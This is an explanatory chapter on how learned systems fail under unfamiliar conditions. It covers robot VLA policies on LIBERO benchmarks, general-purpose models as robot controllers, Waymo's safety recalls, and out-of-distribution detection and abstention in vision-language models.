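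Researchers usually test these models on LIBERO, a collection of simulated household tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. It has four standard suites of ten tasks each. According to *When Does Language Matter?* (2026), the Spatial suite varies the layout, the Object suite varies the objects, the Goal suite varies only the goal, and the Long suite combines all three in tasks with several stages.

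Leading models complete more than 90% of LIBERO's test episodes, but the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, except for differences in the objects' starting positions that people can hardly see. Each task has 50 demonstrations in almost the same layout. Reaching for the salad dressing is therefore nearly the same movement as reaching for its usual place, just as reaching the coin was the same as running right in CoinRun's training levels.

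### Moved objects and changed tasks

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) changed one thing at a time in the LIBERO tasks. The table averages success rates over the four suites, using figures from the benchmark's public leaderboard, which Singh and Kanjilal (2026) reproduce in *RageVLA*. Pi0 and Pi0.5 are models from the company Physical Intelligence.

| What changed | OpenVLA | Pi0 | Pi0.5 |
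|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, texture or size of objects | 93% | 91% | 96% |
| Positions of objects | 0% | 0% | 21% |
| Wording of the instruction | 97% | 91% | 96% |
| The task, such as which object to move | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Surroundings | 68% | 39% | 53% |

In the position test, objects swap places and the instruction stays the same. Pi0.5 completed 38% of these episodes in the Goal suite, where the other two models scored zero. Zhou and colleagues attribute Pi0.5's greater tolerance of moved objects to a larger network and more varied training data.

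The scores for changed tasks are probably too low. Singh and Kanjilal explain that the benchmark's software takes the instruction from a file name, which stays the same when the task changes. Many test programs therefore gave the robot the old instruction but scored it on the new task. It is unclear which leaderboard entries this affects. Pi0.5 succeeded 26% of the time when an independent tester gave it the new instruction.

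Other results support the higher figure. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, report success rates of 24.8% for Pi0.5 on changed tasks and 26.8% with moved objects. *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026) gives 21.45% and 18.05% for a different model. Even the better VLAs therefore succeed only about a quarter of the time under these changes, down from above 90%.

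High scores elsewhere in the table are weak evidence of understanding. A robot that repeats its training movements will still succeed if an object's colour or the instruction's wording changes, because the same movements complete the task.

### Seven kinds of change

Fei and colleagues tested ten models, some of them variants of one another, under seven kinds of change. The table gives the average success rate across all ten, then the rates for three closely related models. RIPT-VLA is OpenVLA-OFT with an extra stage of reinforcement learning. The last column shows results for a version of OpenVLA-OFT without the camera on the robot's wrist.

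| What changed | Ten models | OpenVLA-OFT | RIPT-VLA | No wrist camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.6% | 97.1% | 97.5% | 95.3% |
| Background | 67.5% | 92.4% | 90.4% | 92.5% |
| Wording of the instruction | 65.3% | 81.5% | 80.1% | 73.2% |
| Lighting | 61.0% | 85.8% | 87.9% | 68.2% |
| Object layout | 60.9% | 77.1% | 76.5% | 72.3% |
| Image noise | 50.8% | 76.7% | 73.8% | 51.4% |
| Robot's starting pose | 30.5% | 37.2% | 36.7% | 43.7% |
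| Camera viewpoint | 28.5% | 59.7% | 58.3% | 16.8% |

A new viewpoint and a new starting pose reduced performance the most. Not all the changes were small, since some moved the main camera to twice its usual distance. Adding a wrist camera helped a great deal with new viewpoints because its close-up view of the gripper stays much the same when the main camera moves.

RIPT-VLA is OpenVLA-OFT with extra training on a sparse reward, which depended only on whether the robot completed the task, so comparing the two is a rare chance to see the effect of reward. The extra training made almost no difference to how well the model coped with any of the changes. However, OpenVLA-OFT already succeeded 97% of the time on the unchanged tasks. If the extra training used those same scenes, the model had few failures to learn from and was not rewarded for handling other scenes.

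Two changes together usually did more harm than their separate effects would suggest. If one change leaves 80% of the original success rate and another leaves 50%, both together would leave 40% if their effects were independent. In tests with OpenVLA-OFT, the success rate under combined changes was consistently lower than the rate calculated this way.

Rewording may have had only a modest effect because the models largely ignore the instruction, not because they understand it well. When Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before in the Object suite. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robot usually carried out the original task. In one case, it picked up the soup after being told to pick up the butter.

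### Replay or poor vision?

A robot may miss a moved object because it locates objects poorly or because it is replaying a learned movement. A robot replaying a movement should head for the object's old position, while poor vision should cause misses in various directions.

Zhou and colleagues observed the second pattern. When they replaced the salad dressing with alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the salad dressing, the gripper still closed where the bottle usually stood. An instruction made of random letters produced almost the same movement as the real one. These are individual examples and give no error rate, but poor vision doesn't easily explain them.

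The robots do use their cameras, however. When Fei and colleagues replaced every camera image with a black one, success fell to nearly zero. When they blacked out only the main camera, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded between 43% and 67% of the time. The image seems to trigger the replay of a familiar movement and guide it over short distances.

A test by Singh and Kanjilal supports this for Pi0.5. They moved the target object along one axis of the table in steps of 7 cm:

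| Distance moved | 0 cm | 7 cm | 14 cm | 21 cm | 28 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pi0.5's success rate | 100% | 91% | 60% | 40% | 11% |

A robot that only repeated a fixed movement would fail whenever the object was outside the gripper's path. Pi0.5 must therefore correct its aim to some extent, but the correction becomes less reliable as the object gets further from its usual place.

### When the scene overrides the instruction

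In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how often robots in a familiar scene do the task they learned there instead of following a new instruction. Their benchmark, LIBERO-CF, has 50 tasks that are possible in LIBERO's scenes but had few or no demonstrations there. For each attempt, they recorded whether the robot touched the object named in the instruction and whether it completed the task. They recorded the same for the task the robot had learned in that scene.

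| Model | Touched the instructed object | Completed the instructed task | Touched the usual object | Completed the usual task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 83.6% | 78.6% |
| Pi0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 63.0% | 45.0% |
| Pi0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 65.6% | 60.9% |

OpenVLA-OFT did the wrong task well, so a general lack of skill cannot explain the failure. This resembles goal misgeneralisation, except that these robots learned by imitating demonstrations, without a reward.

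The scene matters because it often gives away the task. With no instruction at all, OpenVLA-OFT still completed 69.1% of normal LIBERO tasks, Pi0.5 51.7% and Pi0 18.5%. In the Goal suite, where the same scene serves every task, none of them exceeded 10.2%. With instructions, all three scored above 95% there. So the models can use language, and seem to have learned to do so mainly where the training scenes made it necessary. (In the blank-instruction test by Fei and colleagues, OpenVLA-OFT's large drop was in the Long suite instead, and the reason for the disagreement is unclear.)

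Fang and colleagues describe the conflict with a formula for the probability of an action $a$, given an observation $o$ and an instruction $l$:

$$P(a\mid o,l)\propto P(a\mid o)\,P(l\mid a,o).$$

The first factor is the prior, or how likely the action is from the scene alone. The second is how well the instruction fits that action. Suppose the scene makes reaching for the soup 95% likely and reaching for the sauce 5% likely. If the instruction fits the sauce ten times better, the probability of reaching for the sauce is still only

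$$\frac{0.05\times 10}{0.05\times 10+0.95}\approx 34\%.$$

The researchers also removed the usual object from some scenes while keeping the new instructions. The three models' average success rate rose from 20% to 40%, so the usual object seems to draw the robot towards the usual task. Having fewer objects in the scene could explain some of the gain, although Fei and colleagues found that adding unrelated objects hardly affected several models, including Pi0.

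A familiar scene leads the robots to act on the scene instead of the instruction, much as a familiar animal led vision-language models to miscount the legs of five-legged dogs. Removing what triggered the error helped in both cases.

One remedy strengthens the instruction without retraining the VLA. It computes the movement twice, with and without the instruction, and exaggerates the difference:

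$$a_{\text{new}}=a_{\text{without}}+\omega\,(a_{\text{with}}-a_{\text{without}}).$$

Suppose the gripper would move 10 cm to the left without the instruction and 2 cm to the left with it. The instruction then shifts the movement 8 cm to the right. Setting $\omega=1.5$ increases that shift to 12 cm, so the gripper moves 2 cm to the right. The best version used a separate network, trained without instructions, to predict the movement without the instruction. It raised Pi0.5's success on the new instructions from 13.2% to 21.7%. If $\omega$ is too large, the robot's movements become inaccurate.

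A few extra demonstrations also helped. On a real robot arm, the researchers gave Pi0.5 20 demonstrations of one task in each scene and zero, one or two of each alternative task. In 40 trials, ten on each of four alternative tasks, it succeeded 3 times with no demonstrations of those tasks, 8 times with one per task and 22 times with two. Adding the remedy raised these totals to 8, 20 and 30. As with the coin that moved in 2% of CoinRun levels, a few examples that distinguish between two possible rules can have a large effect.

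### Rearranging the demonstrations

Singh and Kanjilal took this idea much further. They divided each LIBERO demonstration into phases, such as approaching a bowl, and linked each phase to the object it involves. A program then moved and turned the objects at random and adjusted the robot's path to match. If $T_o$ is the old position and orientation of an object and $\tilde T_o$ the new one, each hand pose $T_e$ becomes

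$$\tilde T_e=\tilde T_o\,T_o^{-1}\,T_e.$$

This keeps the hand's movement the same relative to the object. If the bowl moves 20 cm to the right, so does the path for grasping it. The program also transferred tasks to other rooms and tables, ran every new path in the simulator and kept only the successful ones. A language model reworded the instructions. This process produced 132,610 training demonstrations from 6,500 human ones.

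RageVLA has 0.21 billion parameters, compared with 3.3 billion for Pi0.5. One part of the model locates the objects in the image, typically to within 3 mm, and lists what they are and where they are. A second part uses this list, the wrist camera's view, a summary of the main image and the instruction to choose the robot's movements.

RageVLA scored 72% on LIBERO-PRO overall, compared with 53% for Pi0.5, the best earlier model on the leaderboard. A slightly larger version reached 73%. RageVLA succeeded 59% of the time with moved objects, 52% on changed tasks and 86% in new surroundings. It also beat Wu and colleagues' model, which is not on the leaderboard and scored 39.3% with moved objects and 37.1% on changed tasks.

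To test whether RageVLA was replaying movements, the researchers left the camera images unchanged but gave it a false list in which the objects had swapped positions. A robot repeating stored paths should still have succeeded in the original layouts, but success in the Object suite fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, so RageVLA must use the positions in the list. Without the list, success stayed at 96.5% in the original layouts but fell to 69% when objects had swapped places. Singh and Kanjilal see this as useful redundancy between the inputs, but it could also mean that some bias toward the original layouts remains.

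Whether this counts as generalisation depends on the training distribution. A layout in which two objects have swapped places is out of distribution for a model trained only on the original demonstrations. For RageVLA, it is one of many layouts that the program could have produced, so the kind of change is familiar even though the exact arrangement may be new. RageVLA has learned a rule that works across a wide range of positions, much as an agent may learn to play new levels from a familiar generator.

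RageVLA's weak points fit this explanation. The program never varied the colour or texture of objects, and RageVLA scored 72% when object appearance changed, compared with 96% for Pi0.5. On changed tasks, RageVLA scored 96% in the Object suite but only 20% in the Goal suite. Choosing a different grocery item for the basket is probably closer to its training than pursuing a different kind of goal.

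Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations. This raised its success rate from 55.6% to 92.8% under new camera viewpoints, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with new starting poses, which the demonstrations did not vary.

This result is still useful because the programmers prepared for the test layouts without copying them, though they had to decide in advance which features should vary. RageVLA also recognises only LIBERO's objects, and its training relied on exact labels from the simulator, which are not available in a real kitchen. Singh and Kanjilal changed both the data and the network's design, so their results do not show how much each contributed.

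### Unfamiliar homes

In 2025, Physical Intelligence tested Pi0.5 on wheeled robots in three real homes that were not in its training data. The robots could do chores such as putting dishes in a sink and tidying a bedroom, though not reliably. The company also varied the number of homes in the training data. With about 100 homes, the model did nearly as well in new rooms as a model trained in those rooms.

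These results are compatible with Pi0.5's failures on LIBERO-PRO. The household training covered many layouts, so the position of a sink was a poor guide to the next movement. The LIBERO demonstrations used a fixed layout, which the model could rely on. The comparison suggests that broad early training does not fully prevent a model from relying on a fixed layout after narrow final training. But the tests use different robots and tasks, so this is only a plausible interpretation.

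### General-purpose models as robot controllers

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model. An OpenAI employee soon used it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that by November, language models held the top two places in the company's ranking of robot controllers, ahead of every model designed specifically for robots.

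*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports success rates above 95% on a group of LIBERO tests that includes LIBERO-PRO. RageVLA therefore holds the record only among VLAs. Before each test, GPT-6 Astra analyzed the training demonstrations and wrote notes and programs to use, and it could take up to ten times the usual number of steps. On one of these benchmarks, an episode took nearly an hour and cost about a dollar, while RageVLA computes its movements in milliseconds.

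The notes helped less on tasks that differed more from the demonstrations. On RoboDojo, a harder benchmark, GPT-6 Astra did worst on the group of tasks that had no demonstrations of their own. This is a milder version of the VLAs' problem. GPT-6 Astra can detect a failed movement and try another, which a policy that only copies demonstrations may never have learned to do.

On real robots, the model worked without demonstrations, though people supplied some written guidance. It succeeded in 17 of 18 attempts to pick up and place rigid objects, but in none of 11 attempts to insert a plug. In one test, a two-armed robot had to put a flower in a vase, but the camera on the arm holding the flower could not see the vase's opening. The model moved the free arm until its camera faced the opening, then inserted the flower.

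Moving the camera to see better is the same strategy as looking from the ledge before choosing an arm of the maze. Human demonstrators rarely move a robot's camera this way because they watch with their own eyes, so a network that copies them has little chance to learn the strategy.

Newer models have improved quickly on real robots. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that the robotics company XDOF tested models on 16 tasks, with 30 trials of each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of trials, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 41.2% two months later. The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

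Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test with more deliberate changes of scene. Each model controlled a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks. It had five practice episodes per task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested on ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting, layouts and task details, such as a different melody to play on a toy piano.

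GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 41. Astra succeeded every time on the toy piano, on an abacus and when fitting a part onto a cart. Every test scene was new, so it could not have succeeded by repeating the movements from one practice scene.

The failures probably have more to do with difficult movements than with unfamiliar rooms. In the navigation task, every model walked the robot to its goal in every episode, although the rooms were new. But all the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher in 90 episodes, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

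## Driverless cars in situations they were not prepared for

In the United States, makers of driverless cars must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has filed several such reports since late 2025. The reports are an unusually good public record of how a partly learned system behaves in situations its engineers did not fully foresee.

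A Waymo car is a more complex system than the agents described so far. It combines cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance using laser pulses, with a detailed map. Software predicts what other road users will do, and engineers also design specific behaviours, such as not blocking a bus. The car can also send a question to a member of staff. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), defines this remote assistance as information or advice from a person in another location. A mistake can therefore start in a sensor, a prediction, a designed rule, a map or a person's reply, whereas the CoinRun agent had only its policy network.

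### Closed freeway lanes

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the restriction covers both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless-testing permit.

*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes two events in the Bay Area that the DMV cited. Three cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280 during a traffic break, in which police hold back the traffic behind them. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that this car briefly drove onto the shoulder before officers blocked its way.

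Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates the closure to 5 November, but the recall documents that Rivers describes list three entries into closed lanes on 9 November. These may be separate events.

The DMV's stated reason was that such entries kept recurring, and Waymo's filing from July supports this. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company lists one event on 11 April and five on 19 April in which its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway roadworks in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. The Washington Times (2026) quotes one passenger as saying that the car "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge".

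Waymo said the Bay Area entries may have happened because the software failed to recognise the construction zone, because it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Suppose a car's lane is ending, with a lorry close on one side and a gap between cones on the other. The car might fall back on steering into empty space, which is a good way to avoid a lorry in ordinary traffic. It might also make the same movement because it had not recognised that the cones marked a closure.

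Waymo's new software recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight against other hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. The company also identified planned roadworks more reliably in advance and made more remote assistance available. Its cars began to return to the freeways on 25 June.

Rivers reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, followed by the three on 9 November. The July filing had listed 13 entries in all. The later incidents show that the remedy was incomplete, but not how much it helped, because nobody outside the company knows how many closures the cars handled correctly. Similarly, KataGo's defence against known attacks left it vulnerable to new ones, although the public accounts do not describe the autumn closures well enough to tell whether they were new in kind.

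Waymo says the November recall concerns "unusual circumstances" in which a car may enter a closed lane and keep driving there. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the company knew of no collisions or injuries from these events and was still working on a remedy. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had meanwhile stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them.

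### Stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for one and then drove around it. The car passed close to students getting off on one side, then drove past the extended stop arm on the other. NHTSA opened an investigation, described in its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

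Waymo explained the error in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. This feature had caused no such trouble until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the road.

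School buses are common, so this is not a simple case of an unfamiliar input. The designed behaviour was sensible when a bus driver wanted to move. It became dangerous when the new predictions wrongly classified a stopped bus as waiting for the car. Testing the behaviour or the predictions alone might have missed the problem.

Waymo installed a correction on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025 and recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. This kind of recall is a software change and doesn't require returning the cars. The company knew of 12 traffic citations related to the error and no collisions.

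Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations NHTSA had identified took place after the correction. The agency therefore opened a new inquiry in November 2026 into whether the correction was adequate. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations, and Atlanta's schools six. Austin's district had also asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when students were travelling to and from school, and Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defect investigations, wrote to the company asking whether it would comply.

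Waymo said in response to the new inquiry that it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). This is encouraging, but a car can illegally pass a school bus without being cited.

### When the car asks a person

One of the later violations had a different cause. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin was picking up students with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. According to the NTSB's reconstruction from video, a Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. The car sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

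The November correction could hardly have prevented this, since the car stayed where it was until a person gave it a wrong answer. Like the agent that looks from the ledge before choosing an arm of the maze, it had paused to gather information, which helps only if the information is accurate. The NTSB's account does not establish whether the car's own sensors still detected the lights and stop arms, or how much weight its software gave to the reply.

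Five human drivers made the same error of passing the bus, four of them before the Waymo car did. The list of violations therefore makes the comparison with people look more one-sided than it is. Calculating a failure rate from the 19 violations in Austin or the six in Atlanta would also require the number of buses that the cars stopped for correctly.

### Floodwater and a hidden police officer

On 20 April 2026, a Waymo car with no passengers reached a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph. The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio. Waymo states in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going.

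The car at least partly recognised the hazard but responded by slowing down, which is reasonable for a large puddle but was wrong here. Methods that flag unfamiliar inputs would therefore solve only part of the problem, because the car also needs something safe to do after the warning.

At first, Waymo used weather limits and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding, rather than teaching them a better response. It was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the recall, and in its reply NHTSA asked Waymo to describe one.

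The other recall of November 2026 concerned intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision. Claims Journal reports that the car had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. A human driver would normally assume that the last instruction still applied. The car may have dropped the instruction once the officer was out of sight, as a policy without memory would, but this is a guess. Waymo completed the update for this recall on 6 November.

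A company that runs its own fleet can respond to a failure by changing what the cars do in that situation or by keeping them out of it. Waymo chose to keep its cars away from floods and, for now, off freeways. Under the rules in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, officials can also close an area to driverless cars during an emergency, and any car already inside must leave. The cars then don't have to recognise every unusual scene themselves, but someone has to send the instruction in time.

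### Which part failed?

These filings are more informative than most public accounts of a commercial system, yet only the school bus recall links an error to a particular software change. For the closed lanes, Waymo's wording could describe an error of perception ("failing to recognize the construction zone") or an error of judgement (giving too much priority to other hazards). An engineer could probably tell which occurred from the car's logs, but a video of the car isn't enough for an outsider to tell.

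The attempt to pass the police is equally hard to interpret. Overtaking a slow vehicle is normal on a freeway, so the car may have treated the patrol cars as ordinary slow traffic. But driving on the shoulder is not normal, which makes that explanation less convincing. In the altered Pong games, researchers could freeze the opponent and keep everything else the same, but nobody outside Waymo can replay the traffic break with ordinary cars in place of the police.

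The filings also do not explain how Waymo trained the learned parts of its system, so these cases cannot show whether learning with or without reward makes such errors more likely. They are good evidence that the errors occur outside the laboratory and can persist after a correction.

### Few crashes, and the same mistake many times

Despite these failures, Waymo's overall safety record looks very good. Rivers cites the company's own claim that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

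Both can be true, because an average over all driving gives very little weight to a rare situation. Suppose that human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles and that a driverless fleet has 82% fewer. Over 270 million miles, the human drivers would have 1,080 such crashes and the fleet about 194. Now add a kind of lane closure that the cars meet once in a million miles and always get wrong. They would drive into 270 of these closures. If one entry in 20 injured somebody, the total would rise by about 14 crashes, and the fleet's rate would be

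$$\frac{194+14}{1080}\approx 19\%$$

of the human rate. The fleet would still have 81% fewer injury crashes than people, despite failing every time in one situation. If nobody were hurt, as in the closed-lane events that Waymo reported in November, the figure would not move at all.

A fleet meets rare situations far more often than a single driver does. If the closure comes up once every million miles, a person who drives 12,000 miles a year would meet it about once in 83 years. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week in October 2025, according to NHTSA, so they would meet it about twice a week. After the Atlanta incident, the agency had a single media report, but it judged from the mileage that earlier incidents of the same kind were likely.

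Cars in a fleet also tend to make the same mistake. If ten human drivers reach a confusing closure separately and each has a 10% chance of driving into it, on average one does, and the chance that seven or more do is about 1 in 110,000. Ten cars with identical software that misreads one closure in ten would also average one error per closure, but all ten would drive into the closures that the software misreads. Real cars arrive at slightly different moments and positions, so their errors would not match perfectly. Even so, seven entries in the Bay Area on one day look much more like the errors of cars with identical software than those of separate human drivers.

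Because the cars share software, corrections also spread quickly. Waymo installed its school bus correction in every affected car within 12 days of starting, far faster than anyone could retrain thousands of human drivers. But the error had also reached the fleet through a routine software release.

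## Whether a system can tell that an input is unfamiliar

A fallback does less harm if a detector first flags the input as unfamiliar, which researchers call out-of-distribution detection. The system can then abstain, slow down or ask for help, as a Waymo car does when it sends a question to remote staff. Current detectors work well on very strange images, such as random noise, but much worse on ordinary-looking photographs of unfamiliar objects. They can also fail to detect any change when only the goal's location is different.

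### Scoring a detector

A detector gives each input a familiarity score and flags as unfamiliar any input that scores below a threshold. The usual measure of a detector's performance is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one.

Suppose three familiar photographs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two unfamiliar ones score 0.7 and 0.3. Of the six pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar photograph, the familiar one scores higher in all but one (0.6 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

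AUROC does not account for how rare unfamiliar inputs are, so a detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms. If a detector flags 80% of unfamiliar images and 3% of familiar ones, and one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar, then in 100,000 images it will raise 80 correct flags and 2,997 false ones.

### Confidence, distance and disagreement

The simplest familiarity score is the network's confidence, usually the probability it gives to its top answer. When an unfamiliar input makes the output revert towards the optimal constant solution, confidence usually falls, so the score should work. But a network that has learned a shortcut can apply the wrong rule with near certainty, and the score would then make an unfamiliar input look familiar.

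Another method measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. A common version is the Mahalanobis distance,

$$d_k(z)=\sqrt{(z-\mu_k)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_k)},$$

where $z$ is the list of features, $\mu_k$ is the average for class $k$, and $\Sigma$ describes how much the features normally vary. If one feature typically varies by 1 and another by 5, a shift of 5 counts as five units in the first and one unit in the second. The detector uses the distance to the nearest class.

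Disagreement among several networks can also signal that an input is unfamiliar. In ExpGen, for example, the agent starts to explore when its policies disagree. With a single language model, researchers can sample several answers. To compute semantic entropy, a baseline in *Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026), they group answers that mean the same thing and measure how widely the answers are spread across the groups. But networks that have all learned the same shortcut will agree on the same wrong answer, so disagreement will not reveal the error.

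### The familiarity hypothesis

A detector might work by picking up something new in an image or by missing something it knows. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, argue that successful detectors mostly do the latter. They studied the maximum logit, which is the highest class score before the network converts its scores to probabilities. The score for class $k$ is

$$\ell_k=\sum_j w_{kj}z_j,$$

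where $z_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ and $w_{kj}$ is its weight for that class. An unfamiliar object activates fewer of the features that count towards any known class, so even its highest score tends to be low.

In a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, images of those classes strongly activated about ten features on average, and images of the other four classes activated about six. Dietterich and Guyer also blurred the main object in photographs to find which features depended on it. Missing object features accounted for nearly all the variation in the familiarity scores of new objects.

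If the hypothesis is right, hiding a familiar object should make it seem unfamiliar. When the known objects were blurred, the AUROC for telling them from new ones fell from 0.67 to 0.54. Training on more classes should also help, by giving the network more specific features. Adding 80 classes to a network's original ten raised the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.89.

The evidence comes from fairly small convolutional networks. Müller and Hein's later finding that unfamiliar images do not generally produce smaller features is a reason for caution. The two findings are compatible, however, because the features could be large overall without being the ones that count towards a known class.

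The hypothesis implies that a detector can miss an unfamiliar object when a familiar one is in the same photograph. Suppose the score for "dog" adds up three features, for fur, snout and paws. A dog activates them at 4, 3 and 3, for a total of 10. An unfamiliar machine activates them at 1, 1 and 0, for a total of 2. A detector that flags scores below 6 will flag the machine when it is alone. If the dog sits beside it, the dog's features keep the score at about 10, and the detector treats the photograph as familiar. This assumes that the machine does not cover the dog or activate features that count against "dog". Dietterich and Guyer suggest finding the separate objects first and scoring each on its own.

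That remedy would not help with a five-legged dog, because all the usual dog features are present and the extra leg is also a familiar part.

### Early tests on captions and questions

*A Baseline for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples in Image Captioning* (Shalev, Shalev and Keshet, 2022) was the first evaluation of whether captioning networks can detect unfamiliar images. The familiarity score was the probability that a network gave to its own caption. Across eight kinds of unfamiliar image, six networks had AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.90. The four networks with separate results by image type had AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.99 on random noise, but only 0.73 to 0.77 on photographs of objects missing from the training data.

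Shalev and colleagues also cropped the photographs so that only the unknown object remained, and the scores hardly changed. Familiar surroundings that mask the object therefore don't seem to explain why unknown objects are difficult to detect. The objects themselves must have looked familiar enough to these networks.

Nouns, verbs and adjectives had lower probabilities in captions for unfamiliar images, while words such as "a" and "in" were just as probable as usual, so only the first group helped to identify unfamiliar images. This fits the idea that a captioning network can keep producing fluent sentences when it no longer identifies what the picture shows.

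Unfamiliar inputs were harder to detect when systems answered questions about images. In 2024, Shi and Lee, in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection in Visual Question Answering*, trained networks on one standard dataset and tested whether they could detect images and questions from others. The networks' confidence in their answers had an average AUROC of only 0.63 to 0.64. One reason is that some questions have few sensible answers, so a network may be confident about a yes-or-no question simply because it has only two options.

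The best method used a separate network that had learned to write questions for images. It scored each question by the probability that this network assigned to it given the image, and did not use the answer. Its average AUROC was 0.82, but on questions about things absent from otherwise ordinary photographs it scored 0.62, while answer confidence scored 0.70 to 0.74.

Results for feature distance were just as uneven. One version separated cartoons from photographs almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999, although Dietterich and Guyer had found distance poor at detecting new objects in photographs. A change of style affects the whole image, whereas a new kind of animal can share most of its features with the old ones. A method that hides part of an image and measures how badly a network fills the gap did far worse than chance on computer-drawn shapes, with an AUROC of 0.016. The network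 could restore these simple drawings easily, so the method rated them as more familiar than the training photographs.

### Confidence and abstention in newer models

Vision-language models have much broader training, but their confidence can still be a poor guide to whether their answers are correct. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an average confidence of 99.9% on 2,000 questions but answered 55.6% of them correctly. Every answer fell in the top confidence range. The method used to combine word probabilities for short answers may partly explain the high confidence.

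*How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (Fauzan and Surya, 2026) added simulated fog to 1,000 photographs and asked five small open models to identify an object in a red box from four options. Qwen3-VL-2B was right 99% of the time in clear air, 74% when visibility was 15.6 metres, and 25% (chance level) at 3.9 metres. In the thickest fog, four of the five models still had an average confidence between 68% and 84%. Their confidence would have been below 30% if they had fully reverted to blind guessing.

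Fauzan and Surya also used AUROC to measure how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. For Qwen3-VL-2B, it fell from 0.98 in light fog to 0.53 in the thickest, so confidence stopped being informative when a warning was most needed. Standard fog tests would not have revealed this, because even their most severe level corresponds to about 55 metres of visibility, where the models still did well.

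An explicit option to abstain worked much better. At 7.8 metres, Qwen3-VL-2B chose "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" for 85% of the questions, but only 53% when the option read "I don't know". On yes-or-no questions about the same objects, the four confident models almost never abstained, whatever the wording.

Models may also have useful information that they do not use in their answers. In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) wrote questions about ordinary photographs, half of which could not be answered from the photograph. They compared how models responded when asked the questions and when asked whether the questions were answerable.

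| Models | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions attempted | Unanswerable questions identified when asked | Answerable questions identified when asked |
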